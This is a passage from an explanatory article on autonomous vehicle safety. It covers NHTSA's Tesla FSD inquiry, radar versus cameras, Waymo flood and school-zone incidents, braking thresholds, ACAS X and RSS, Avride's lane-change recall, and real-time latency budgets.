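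Other requests concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. NHTSA wants the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the threshold at which it triggers, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system missed real hazards more often as a result. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. One possible reason is that there were too many false alarms, but Tesla has not publicly explained the change.

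In the letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to take over in a whiteout. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

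Little of Tesla's account is public. Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire answer it gave in 2025, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on driver alerts and individual crashes, but not the one on intervals. Tesla does not appear to have published any of its answers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla hit a patrol car in California on 13 October, describes the engineering analysis as still under way. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that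 poor visibility played a part.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The investigation has revived the argument about whether cameras alone are enough. One of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric vehicles, interprets the request as directed at Tesla's decision to remove radar. The document is not public, and despite its suggestive title, it could be anything from a warning to a list of cases in which radar had helped.

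One reason to add radar is that fog barely weakens its signal and sun glare does not affect it. Car radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are typically some hundredths of a millimetre across, so the waves pass almost undisturbed. In fog with a visibility of 60 metres, a radar signal loses only a few per cent of its strength travelling to a van 60 metres away and back.

Radar also measures closing speed directly, while a single camera has to infer it from how fast an object grows in the image. Suppose the van is 40 pixels wide at 60 metres. After 0.1 seconds at a closing speed of 20 m/s, it is 58 metres away and 41.4 pixels wide. A one-pixel error in measuring that growth shifts the calculated speed by about 14 m/s. Over a full second the van grows to 60 pixels, and the same error shifts the speed by less than 1 m/s. A camera can therefore measure speed well if it keeps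 the van in view for long enough, but fog shortens that time.

Lidar helps less than radar in fog because its light has to cross the fog twice. In the same fog, the echo from a van 60 metres away is about 0.25% as strong as it would be in clear air.

Tesla's supporters can point to drawbacks of combining different sensors. Traditional car radars give false echoes, and their resolution is too low to separate a stopped car from a nearby bridge or metal sign. The software also has to resolve every disagreement between radar and camera. Cameras capture most of the information needed to drive, including colours, signs and brake lights, and are cheap enough to put in every car.

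Musk's position seems to have been less absolute than the slogan. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's, says he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar plus cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar existed. It also says that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sun could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. High-resolution radars have since become common, according to the report, which weakens his argument even if it was sound in 2021.

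Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. If this means the network gets the sensor's raw brightness values instead of a processed picture, it could recover detail that the processing used to discard, but not detail from pixels that had already reached the maximum brightness they can record, or contrast lost in fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

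A camera-only car could be safe in fog if it always drove slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, a car that can detect a stopped van at 30 metres should go no faster than 17 m/s (62 km/h). Radar would let it go faster, or protect it if it misjudged the visibility. So the argument for using cameras alone depends on a monitor that reliably measures how far they can see, and NHTSA's evidence so far suggests that Tesla's does not. Such a monitor is also harder to build without radar, because the same fog or sun affects all the forward cameras.

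The evidence does not yet show how many crashes radar would prevent, because nobody has published crash rates in fog or glare for otherwise similar cars with and without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distances at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone. Those data would be better evidence on this question than anything now public.

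### When the car sees the hazard and drives into it

Better sensors do not help if the software draws the wrong conclusion from what they detect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek in San Antonio, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar and radar, and the recall report contains no indication that any of them failed.

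None of those sensors can readily measure the depth of muddy water. A car floats when it displaces its own weight in water, so a 2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres starts to float when the water rises about 25 centimetres above that underside. A current can push it off the road before it floats. From a distance, water that deep may look much like a wide puddle, but a car that stopped at every puddle would block traffic on rainy days.

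Slowing down was the wrong compromise here. It works for an isolated radar echo because the next reading can show whether something is there, but approaching water slowly does not reveal its depth before the car enters it. The car would have done better to stop at the edge and treat the depth as unknown until it had other evidence, such as a vehicle ahead getting through.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, it narrowed their operational design domain as an interim remedy, changing the cars' maps and adding weather restrictions to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May it was still developing the permanent remedy. Under the interim one, people and programs that predict where water will be decide which roads to avoid, instead of the car, which could detect the water.

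Weather predictions can be late. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road and stopped, according to a company statement reported by Quartz (2026). Waymo said roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts are only one of its inputs, but did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. One passenger said her taxi tried to pull over for safety but got stuck in a church car park that was also flooded.

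The same thing happened on a larger scale in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but at least five of its cars still stopped in flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes two of them blocking traffic. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 that morning, after the cars had entered the water.

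Before the next storm, Waymo took its Bay Area taxis out of service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It did not say when they would return.

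## Choosing an action while the facts are uncertain

The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood but could not determine how deep it was, and it drove in. Sensors and detectors usually leave some doubt, so the planning software has to account for both how likely each possibility is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### How likely a hazard must be before the car brakes

Suppose something in the road ahead may be a person or may be a drifting bag, and the probability that it is a real hazard is p. If the car brakes for a bag, it pays the cost of a false alarm, F, which covers the discomfort, the delay and the risk that another car will hit it from behind. If it drives on and hits a person, it pays the much larger cost of a miss, M. On average, braking costs (1 − p) × F and driving on costs p × M, so braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranging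 gives the threshold:

brake if p > F / (F + M)

If hitting a person is 999 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is a person exceeds 1 in 1,000, even if the object is almost certainly a bag. A threshold of 50% would be right only if the two mistakes were equally bad. Engineers have to choose the ratio themselves, and doubling it roughly halves the threshold.

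The formula assumes that braking prevents the harm completely. If braking only reduces the harm from M to R, its benefit is M − R, which replaces M in the formula. The benefit is still large when a car can slow from 60 km/h to 30 km/h before it hits someone, which is why Uber's rule of suppressing hard braking at Tempe made so little sense.

The formula also needs a well-calibrated probability, because a car that underestimates hazards will drive on in cases where it should brake.

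### Why false alarms still matter

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a little noise can trigger an emergency stop. If noise pushes the estimate over the threshold in 1 decision out of 100,000, a car that makes ten decisions a second will stop needlessly about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 10,800 needless stops a day. If only 1 in 1,000 of those stops led to a rear-end collision, the fleet would cause about 11 crashes a day.

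The car can reduce this problem by using milder responses as well as emergency stops. The following costs are invented, but they show how a milder response changes the thresholds:

| Action | Cost if the road is clear | Cost if a person is there |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow gently | 1 | 400 |
| Brake hard | 20 | 100 |

With these penalties, the best action is to drive on if the probability that a person is ahead is below about 0.2%, slow gently if it is between 0.2% and 6%, and brake hard if it is above 6%. This is why a car should slow gently for an isolated radar echo.

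Waiting can also be worthwhile. With the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, a car at 20 m/s needs 38.6 metres to stop. If the doubtful object is 60 metres away, the car can take about ten more readings before it has to brake hard, and those readings may show that the object is a bag. A rule that compares the expected consequences of each action at a single moment leaves out this benefit. To include it, the software has to plan a sequence of decisions and account for what it may learn between them.

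### Planning with probabilities

The standard framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Engineers list the possible states and the available actions. They then specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and assign a penalty to each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the machine's sensors do not reveal the state exactly. The machine instead works with a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every new reading. The aim is to find, for every belief, the action with the lowest expected total penalty.

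Solving such a problem exactly is rarely practical because there are so many possible beliefs. With probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 possible beliefs for 10 states and about 20 million for 20 states. Real systems use shortcuts, and one of the best documented is in ACAS X, a system that warns pilots when another aircraft gets dangerously close.

ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which the US required on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how both work. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it calculates how much separation a climb and a descent would each give, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the better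 direction, then the weakest instruction that still gives enough separation.

Simulations suggest that the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow it. But it can fail when people do something its rules don't cover. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and these are hard to reduce because changing one rule can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

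### How ACAS X calculates its decisions

The developers of ACAS X replaced the hand-written rules with a large table of costs. For instructions to climb or descend, five variables describe the state:

- the difference in altitude between the two aircraft
- the aircraft's own rate of climb or descent
- the other aircraft's rate of climb or descent
- the time until they are too close horizontally
- the previous instruction, if any

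The version for larger drones, ACAS Xu, can also tell the aircraft to turn. Its horizontal logic uses seven variables to choose between giving no instruction and ordering a weak or strong turn to the left or right, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Engineers keep the number of variables small because each one multiplies the size of the lookup table. If each variable could take 20 values, five variables would give 3.2 million states and seven would give 1.28 billion.

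The system assigns a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction, which discourages needless alerts. These penalties do not measure actual harm. The developers spent 15 months adjusting the system, simulating encounters and then changing the logic until the balance between safety and alerts was acceptable.

A computer then fills in the table before any aircraft flies with it, using a method that mathematicians call dynamic programming. It starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and works backwards:

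cost of an action = its immediate cost + the average, over the possible next states, of the lowest cost available there

The average weights each possible next state by its probability. ACAS X's model allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late.

For example, suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 50. In one state just before the aircraft meet, doing nothing carries a 2% risk of collision, so its average penalty is 200. An instruction to climb cuts the risk to 0.1%, so its average penalty is 50 + 10 = 60, the lowest available in that state. One step earlier, suppose the aircraft has an even chance of reaching that state or of passing safely with no alert. Doing nothing at that point has an average penalty of 0.5 × 60 = 30, while an immediate alert has a penalty of at least 50, so it is better to wait.

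The real method can also favour waiting. If both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait until it is clear whether the other one will pass above or below. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the system also gives no instruction when neither climbing nor descending can prevent a collision, because an alert would add a penalty without any benefit. Car designers should not copy this last behaviour, because braking late can still save a pedestrian's life, whereas a late manoeuvre may do nothing to soften a mid-air collision.

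### Using the table when the state is uncertain

In flight, ACAS X looks up the costs for each state that its sensors consider possible and averages them according to its belief. Suppose the other aircraft is probably slightly above, but may be slightly below. With invented costs, the calculation looks like this:

| Instruction | Cost if it is above | Cost if it is below | Average if 60% likely above | Average if 90% likely above |
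|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 900 | 60 | 564 | 816 |
| Descend | 60 | 900 | 396 | 144 |
| None yet | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The best choice is to wait at 60% and to descend at 90%. TCAS uses a single best estimate of the other aircraft's position, so it cannot make this distinction in the same way. However, it withholds an instruction if it is very unsure of the other aircraft's track.

This shortcut, which researchers call QMDP, is fast because the hard calculation is already done. But the values in the table are calculated as if the exact state will be known from the next step onwards, so QMDP never chooses an action for the information it might provide. A car at a blind junction often has to edge forward to get a better view, and planning software that used QMDP would not count that view as a benefit.

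ACAS X adds further penalties during the flight, for example to discourage descending close to the ground. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and tells the other which direction to avoid. If several other aircraft are nearby, ACAS X evaluates each instruction against each aircraft and picks the instruction whose worst expected result is least bad.

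### Fewer alerts and fewer near-collisions

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) compares a development version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulated encounters. A near-collision means that two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in 293,101 encounters | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversed instructions in the same encounters | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |
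| Near-collisions per 10,000, in a set of 75 million encounters | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| Near-collisions per 10,000, in a set of 100,000 encounters | 411 | 187 | 54% |

Most importantly, ACAS X reduced both alerts and near-collisions. Simply making TCAS less sensitive would have reduced alerts but caused it to miss more real dangers. ACAS X therefore seems to be better at distinguishing dangerous encounters from harmless ones.

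The size of the safety gain is less certain, ranging from 17% to 54% depending on the set of encounters. The figures also come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X, and depend on how well the simulations represent real pilots and aircraft. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as TCAS's successor in September 2018.

### A rule for keeping a safe distance

A table like this is harder to build for a car. ACAS X usually deals with one other aircraft, but a busy junction may contain dozens of road users, and each adds several variables. Some developers therefore use fixed safety rules that do not require the car to estimate how likely other drivers are to take a particular action.

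The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It begins with five common-sense rules. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where its view is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

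They turn the rule about the car in front into a formula, based on the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The car behind happens to be speeding up, and continues to do so until its response time is over. It then brakes at a rate that it can always achieve. For the car behind to stop in time, the gap must be at least

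v × τ + a × τ² / 2 + (v + a × τ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c)

where v and u are the speeds of the cars behind and in front, τ is the response time, a is the acceleration of the car behind during that time, b is its braking and c is the braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is

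10 + 0.25 + 55.13 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

At this speed, that is almost exactly the two-second gap many drivers learn, but at 40 m/s the formula requires 130 metres, or more than three seconds.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car must begin to brake within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room to respond. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for two cars driving towards each other.

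RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It cannot promise that the car will never be in one, because a car with others on every side cannot stop them from hitting it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS mainly as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check. RSS does not choose the route or the manoeuvre.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

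Most criticism of RSS concerns the assumptions behind its proof. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the distance formula with support from Intel, Mobileye's owner. They confirmed it for common situations but found several ways it could fail in real traffic.

It is impossible to know in advance how hard the car in front will brake. Better tyres can make it brake harder, and it may stop almost instantly if it hits a boulder. In the worst case that RSS allows, a car following 40.4 metres behind at 20 m/s would then hit it at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Assuming a higher maximum braking rate for the car in front makes the guarantee more reliable but requires a longer gap. Assuming that every car in front is already stationary would require a gap of 65.4 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge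 this trade-off and want regulators to choose the values.

The car's own braking is uncertain too, because it depends on ice, slopes, curves and the condition of the brakes. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s with different combinations of braking. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, if the car behind had excellent grip and the one in front had little, to 727 metres, if the car behind was on ice and the one in front was not. A single worst-case gap for all conditions would therefore be impractical on a dry road.

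Measurement errors also matter, because the formula treats speeds and distances as exact. If the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s but the software measures 21, the calculated gap in the example is 2.6 metres too short.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions. It compares only where the two cars come to rest, which works if the car in front has the better brakes. Suppose instead that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the car in front at 4 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula then gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car behind would stop in a shorter distance. But the car behind is still speeding up during its response time while the car in front slows down, so it needs a gap of 1.9 metres to avoid a collision before they stop. The researchers' corrected formula covers this case.

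One proposal for dealing with changing conditions is to divide the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry level roads or icy hills, each with its own limits and safety proof. The car then has to work out which part it is in, and the uncertainty is concentrated in that judgment. If the software mistakes an icy road for a wet one, the proof for wet roads doesn't guarantee safety.

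### Driving past what the car cannot see

A safe gap to the car in front does not protect a child who is hidden behind a parked van. The car has to allow for people it has not detected, and the main way to do so is to slow down. Suppose a child could run into its path 5 metres ahead. With a latency of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies

v × 0.5 + v² / 14 ≤ 5

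The highest speed at which the car can stop in time is 5.6 m/s (20 km/h). With 10 metres of clear view, it is 8.8 m/s (32 km/h). Keeping further away from parked cars also helps, because each extra metre gives the car another third of a second if the child runs at 3 m/s.

Slowing to 20 km/h beside every parked car, in case it hides a child, is the kind of caution that Koopman and colleagues say would cause gridlock. They suggest that software should judge the risk from the context, as human drivers do. The risk is low in the middle of the night and higher if children are nearby, and a ball rolling into the road should make the car slow down sharply.

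Developers can adapt the threshold for braking to this choice. Driving along a 200-metre street at 5.6 m/s instead of 10 m/s takes about 16 seconds longer. Suppose slowing down would prevent a collision if a child ran out, and the developers consider preventing one such collision worth 50 years of delay in total, or about 1.6 billion seconds. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance of a child running out is more than 1 in 100 million each time a car passes. The chance might be lower than that on an empty street at three in the morning, but almost certainly not beside a school at drop-off time. These chances are too small to measure on any one street, so developers have to estimate them from similar places.

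### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. She fell when the Waymo car hit her, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

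The car had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. The company also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

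That is a large difference, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. It is also plausible, because if the car and the human both braked at 7 m/s², the human would only have to start braking 0.3 seconds later to hit her at 14 mph. But Waymo gives only the model's result for this crash. Its link to the model, reproduced in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, leads to a general post from 2022 about comparing its cars with human drivers.

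The main objection to Waymo's comparison is that it starts the human driver in the same place and at the same speed as the car, so it tests only how quickly each would react. Philip Koopman, one of the researchers who examined RSS, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. He notes that young drivers have faster reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wants Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she came out from between the vehicles.

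A rough calculation supports Koopman's point about speed. With the latency and braking assumed earlier, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph before the impact must have begun reacting when the girl was about 7.4 metres away. From 15 mph (24 km/h), the same car would have stopped in 6.6 metres, before reaching her. Waymo has not published the actual distance or braking rate, but the result does not depend much on latency, because a car braking this hard needs only about half a metre to lose its last 6 mph. The girl had also nearly crossed in front of the car, which hit her near its right headlight, so she might have got clear if it had arrived slightly later.

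The 15 mph limit applied to the stretch of road that the car had just left. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of that stretch, where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h), so the car was driving well below the limit. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that many human drivers exceed the limit in school zones, and he is right that a faster car would have done more harm. But the risk from hidden children did not fall sharply where the limit changed, so obeying the limit does not show that the car was careful enough.

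NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day, the school and the children nearby. The agency says a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also in the area. All of these were signs of higher risk before the girl appeared. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

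Waymo and Koopman are partly answering different questions. Waymo's comparison suggests that the car chose well once it had detected the girl. But the stronger evidence supports Koopman on the car's earlier choice to drive at 17 mph past a queue of vehicles near a school.

### Avride's lane changes

An overly cautious car may wait for a perfect gap and never change lanes. With the values used earlier, RSS requires 14 metres between two cars travelling at 10 m/s, but drivers in heavy traffic often leave less. Developers therefore have to make their cars somewhat assertive, and a US investigation of the robotaxi company Avride shows how this can go wrong.

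In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) began investigating 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin, Texas. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into or just in front of other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Avride had about 200 cars, and each one that crashed had an operator in the driver's seat.

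In one case, an Avride car merged into a van while avoiding a truck, according to Jones in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*. The car avoided one collision by causing another, which the last RSS rule is meant to prevent. Avride's software was not clearly at fault in every crash, because in some of them other drivers had turned into its cars.

A car may drive too assertively because its developers penalized delay too heavily relative to a collision, or because its software underestimates the chance of a collision. If the software puts the risk of a collision during a lane change at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 50, a rule against risks above 1 in 1,000 will not prevent the lane change. In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles, and its explanation suggests that the software underestimated the risk. The company said that in some situations the system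 could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

Avride responded by limiting the car's sideways movements, restricting which lanes it could enter and blocking lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Such limits can stop a bad manoeuvre regardless of the planning software's confidence level. But they still depend on detecting the other vehicle and predicting its path well enough to identify a conflict.

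The operators were a weak safeguard because the cars could swerve with little warning. Jones found only one crash report that mentioned an operator trying to intervene. Avride has since added an alert for the operators.

It is hard to tell how well the remedy works, because Avride does not say how many of the 21 incidents it lists involved cars with the new software. The incidents occurred between December and April. Avride released the updates between January and March 2026 and finished installing them on 27 April. The recall also covers only sideways manoeuvres, not the crashes in which Avride's cars failed to slow for a vehicle ahead or hit a stationary object in their own lane.

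## Meeting the deadline for each decision

The stopping-distance calculation allows the example car a total of half a second of latency across every stage from the camera to the brakes. If the stages take longer, the car may make the right decision too late for it to help.

### Where the time goes

Engineers use a latency budget to divide the total among the stages. The figures below are invented, but they show how a car that usually meets its deadline can sometimes miss it badly:

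| Stage | Typical time | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing and reading out the image | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Sending it to the computer | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Recognition and tracking | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Waiting between stages | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Prediction and planning | 70 ms | 150 ms |
| Sending the brake command and building up pressure | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 380 ms | 700 ms |

A car travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) that can just stop before an obstacle with a latency of 0.5 seconds will hit it at 27 km/h if the latency is 0.7 seconds, assuming the same hard braking as earlier.

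The time data spend waiting between programs is easy to overlook because no single program is slow. If the planning software starts a new calculation every 100 milliseconds, a list of objects that arrives just after one has begun waits nearly 100 milliseconds for the next. The average wait is 50 milliseconds. A chain of three such programs could add up to 300 milliseconds of waiting.

Researchers have studied these delays in Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs on ROS 2, a widely used framework in which separate robot programs exchange messages. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) distinguishes communication latency, the time a message takes to reach a program, from idle latency, the time the data then wait in the program until a timer triggers their use.

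*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes an experiment in which Autoware's idle time and total latency both rose when the software gave incoming messages priority over timers. A program can then be so busy receiving new data that it uses the data late. Latency also rose when the processor varied its clock speed or ran two programs simultaneously on one core. These features are meant to save power or get more work done overall, but they don't help a program finish by a fixed time.

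### Finding the worst case

A car that makes ten decisions a second and meets 99.9% of its deadlines still makes 36 late decisions an hour. Late decisions tend to happen in places such as a junction full of pedestrians, where the software has more to calculate and a delay is more dangerous. An average taken over hours of quiet driving understates how often decisions are late in these places.

Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time, the longest that a program can take on a given computer if no other program interrupts it. One method is to analyse the code without running it. The analysis finds the longest route through the program, using a limit on how often each loop can repeat and a model of how long the processor takes over each instruction. Suppose the planning software checks 50 possible paths against at most 200 road users, and each check takes at most 10 microseconds.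 The longest total is

50 × 200 × 10 microseconds = 0.1 seconds

Without the limit of 200 road users, the time needed for each decision would have no upper bound, so engineers have to set a limit and decide which road users the software can ignore when there are more.

The other method is to run the program many times, in the hardest scenes engineers can devise, and add a margin to the longest time measured. This works on any computer, but the result may be too short if the scenes miss the slowest case. Analysing the code avoids that weakness, but requires details of the processor that chip makers often keep secret. If the analysis must assume that every memory access is slow, its bound may also be several times longer than any real run.

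A program usually shares its processor with others, so engineers also have to calculate how long those can hold it up. With priority scheduling, an urgent program interrupts a less urgent one. Under a common rule, called rate-monotonic scheduling, the programs that run most often get the highest priority. If a program's worst-case execution time is C, and each program with a higher priority takes up to Cᵢ and starts every Tᵢ, the longest time R that it needs to finish satisfies

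R = C + sum over higher-priority programs of (R / Tᵢ, rounded up) × Cᵢ

Suppose brake control takes 2 milliseconds and runs every 10 milliseconds, tracking takes 10 and runs every 50, and planning takes 40 and runs every 100. In the worst case, brake control interrupts planning 8 times and tracking interrupts it twice, so planning finishes after 40 + 16 + 20 = 76 milliseconds. Planning's own calculation could take up to 60 milliseconds and still meet the 100-millisecond deadline. The formula assumes a single processor core and no delay from switching between tasks.

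*Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) applied this rule to ROS 2. The researchers ran a simulated version of Autoware on two cores of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and measured the time from lidar data to a collision estimate. ROS 2's default scheduler was 2.6 times slower than theirs on the same hardware. The ratio may be different on a car's much more powerful computer.

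### Why the same program is sometimes slower

Priorities don't solve every timing problem, because programs on different cores still compete for memory. *DeepPicar* (2017) measured this on a model car steered by a neural network. When other programs wrote large amounts of data to memory, the network took up to 11.6 times as long to run. At that rate, the 80 milliseconds allowed for recognition in the example budget would become 0.93 seconds, and the car in that example would travel almost 19 metres in that time.

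The researchers designed those programs to create as much memory traffic as possible, so ordinary driving software should cause less of a slowdown. But memory traffic can also slow accelerators, the special hardware for neural networks. In *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019), four memory-heavy programs made an accelerator 2.5 times slower. Programs whose data fitted into each core's private memory did not slow it down.

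Most recognition networks run on graphics processors, which can do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers can divide such a processor's cores between two programs, but the programs still share a cache and the path to the main memory. *PairSight* (2026) found that this shared path causes most of the remaining slowdown, and gives an approximate formula:

time = computing time + memory accesses × (normal access time + queueing time)

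Suppose two network operations each take 30 milliseconds when run alone. The first spends 10 milliseconds computing and makes 100,000 memory accesses of 0.2 microseconds each. The second spends 28 milliseconds computing and makes 10,000 accesses of the same length. If another program adds 0.3 microseconds of queueing to each access, the first operation takes 60 milliseconds and the second takes 33. Engineers who test each operation by itself would not discover this difference.

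Computing time also depends on the scene. A detector that proposes many overlapping boxes in a crowd takes longer to remove the duplicates. The time needed to predict road users' movements can grow faster than their number, because they react to one another. Ten road users form 45 pairs, but 100 form 4,950. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) concluded that variation in networks' running times makes safety-critical tasks significantly harder to schedule.

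### How delay makes a loop unstable

Delay lengthens the stopping distance in emergency braking. In steering, it can make the car's corrections increase the error they are meant to reduce. Suppose the car drifts to the left of its lane and the software steers right. If the correction takes effect late, the car may already be back in the centre and be pushed out to the right. The next correction may then push it further left than it first drifted.

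Control engineers calculate how much delay a loop can tolerate from two quantities. The crossover frequency is the frequency of weaving at which a signal that passes once round the loop comes back at the same strength. If the correction is also half a cycle late at that frequency, it arrives when the error has reversed, and the weaving continues indefinitely. The phase margin is how far the loop is from being half a cycle late, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. Any extra delay uses up this margin:

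delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A control loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second has a delay margin of about 0.16 seconds. That is an eighth of the 1.26 seconds one full weave takes at that frequency, because 45 degrees is an eighth of a full cycle.

If engineers tuned the steering for the typical times in the example budget, a crowded scene that raised recognition time from 80 to 200 milliseconds would use up three-quarters of the delay margin. The car would probably stay stable, but it would weave several times before settling. Halving the crossover frequency while keeping the same phase margin doubles the delay margin to 0.31 seconds, but the car then corrects more slowly when a gust of wind pushes it sideways.

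### Working with data that are already old

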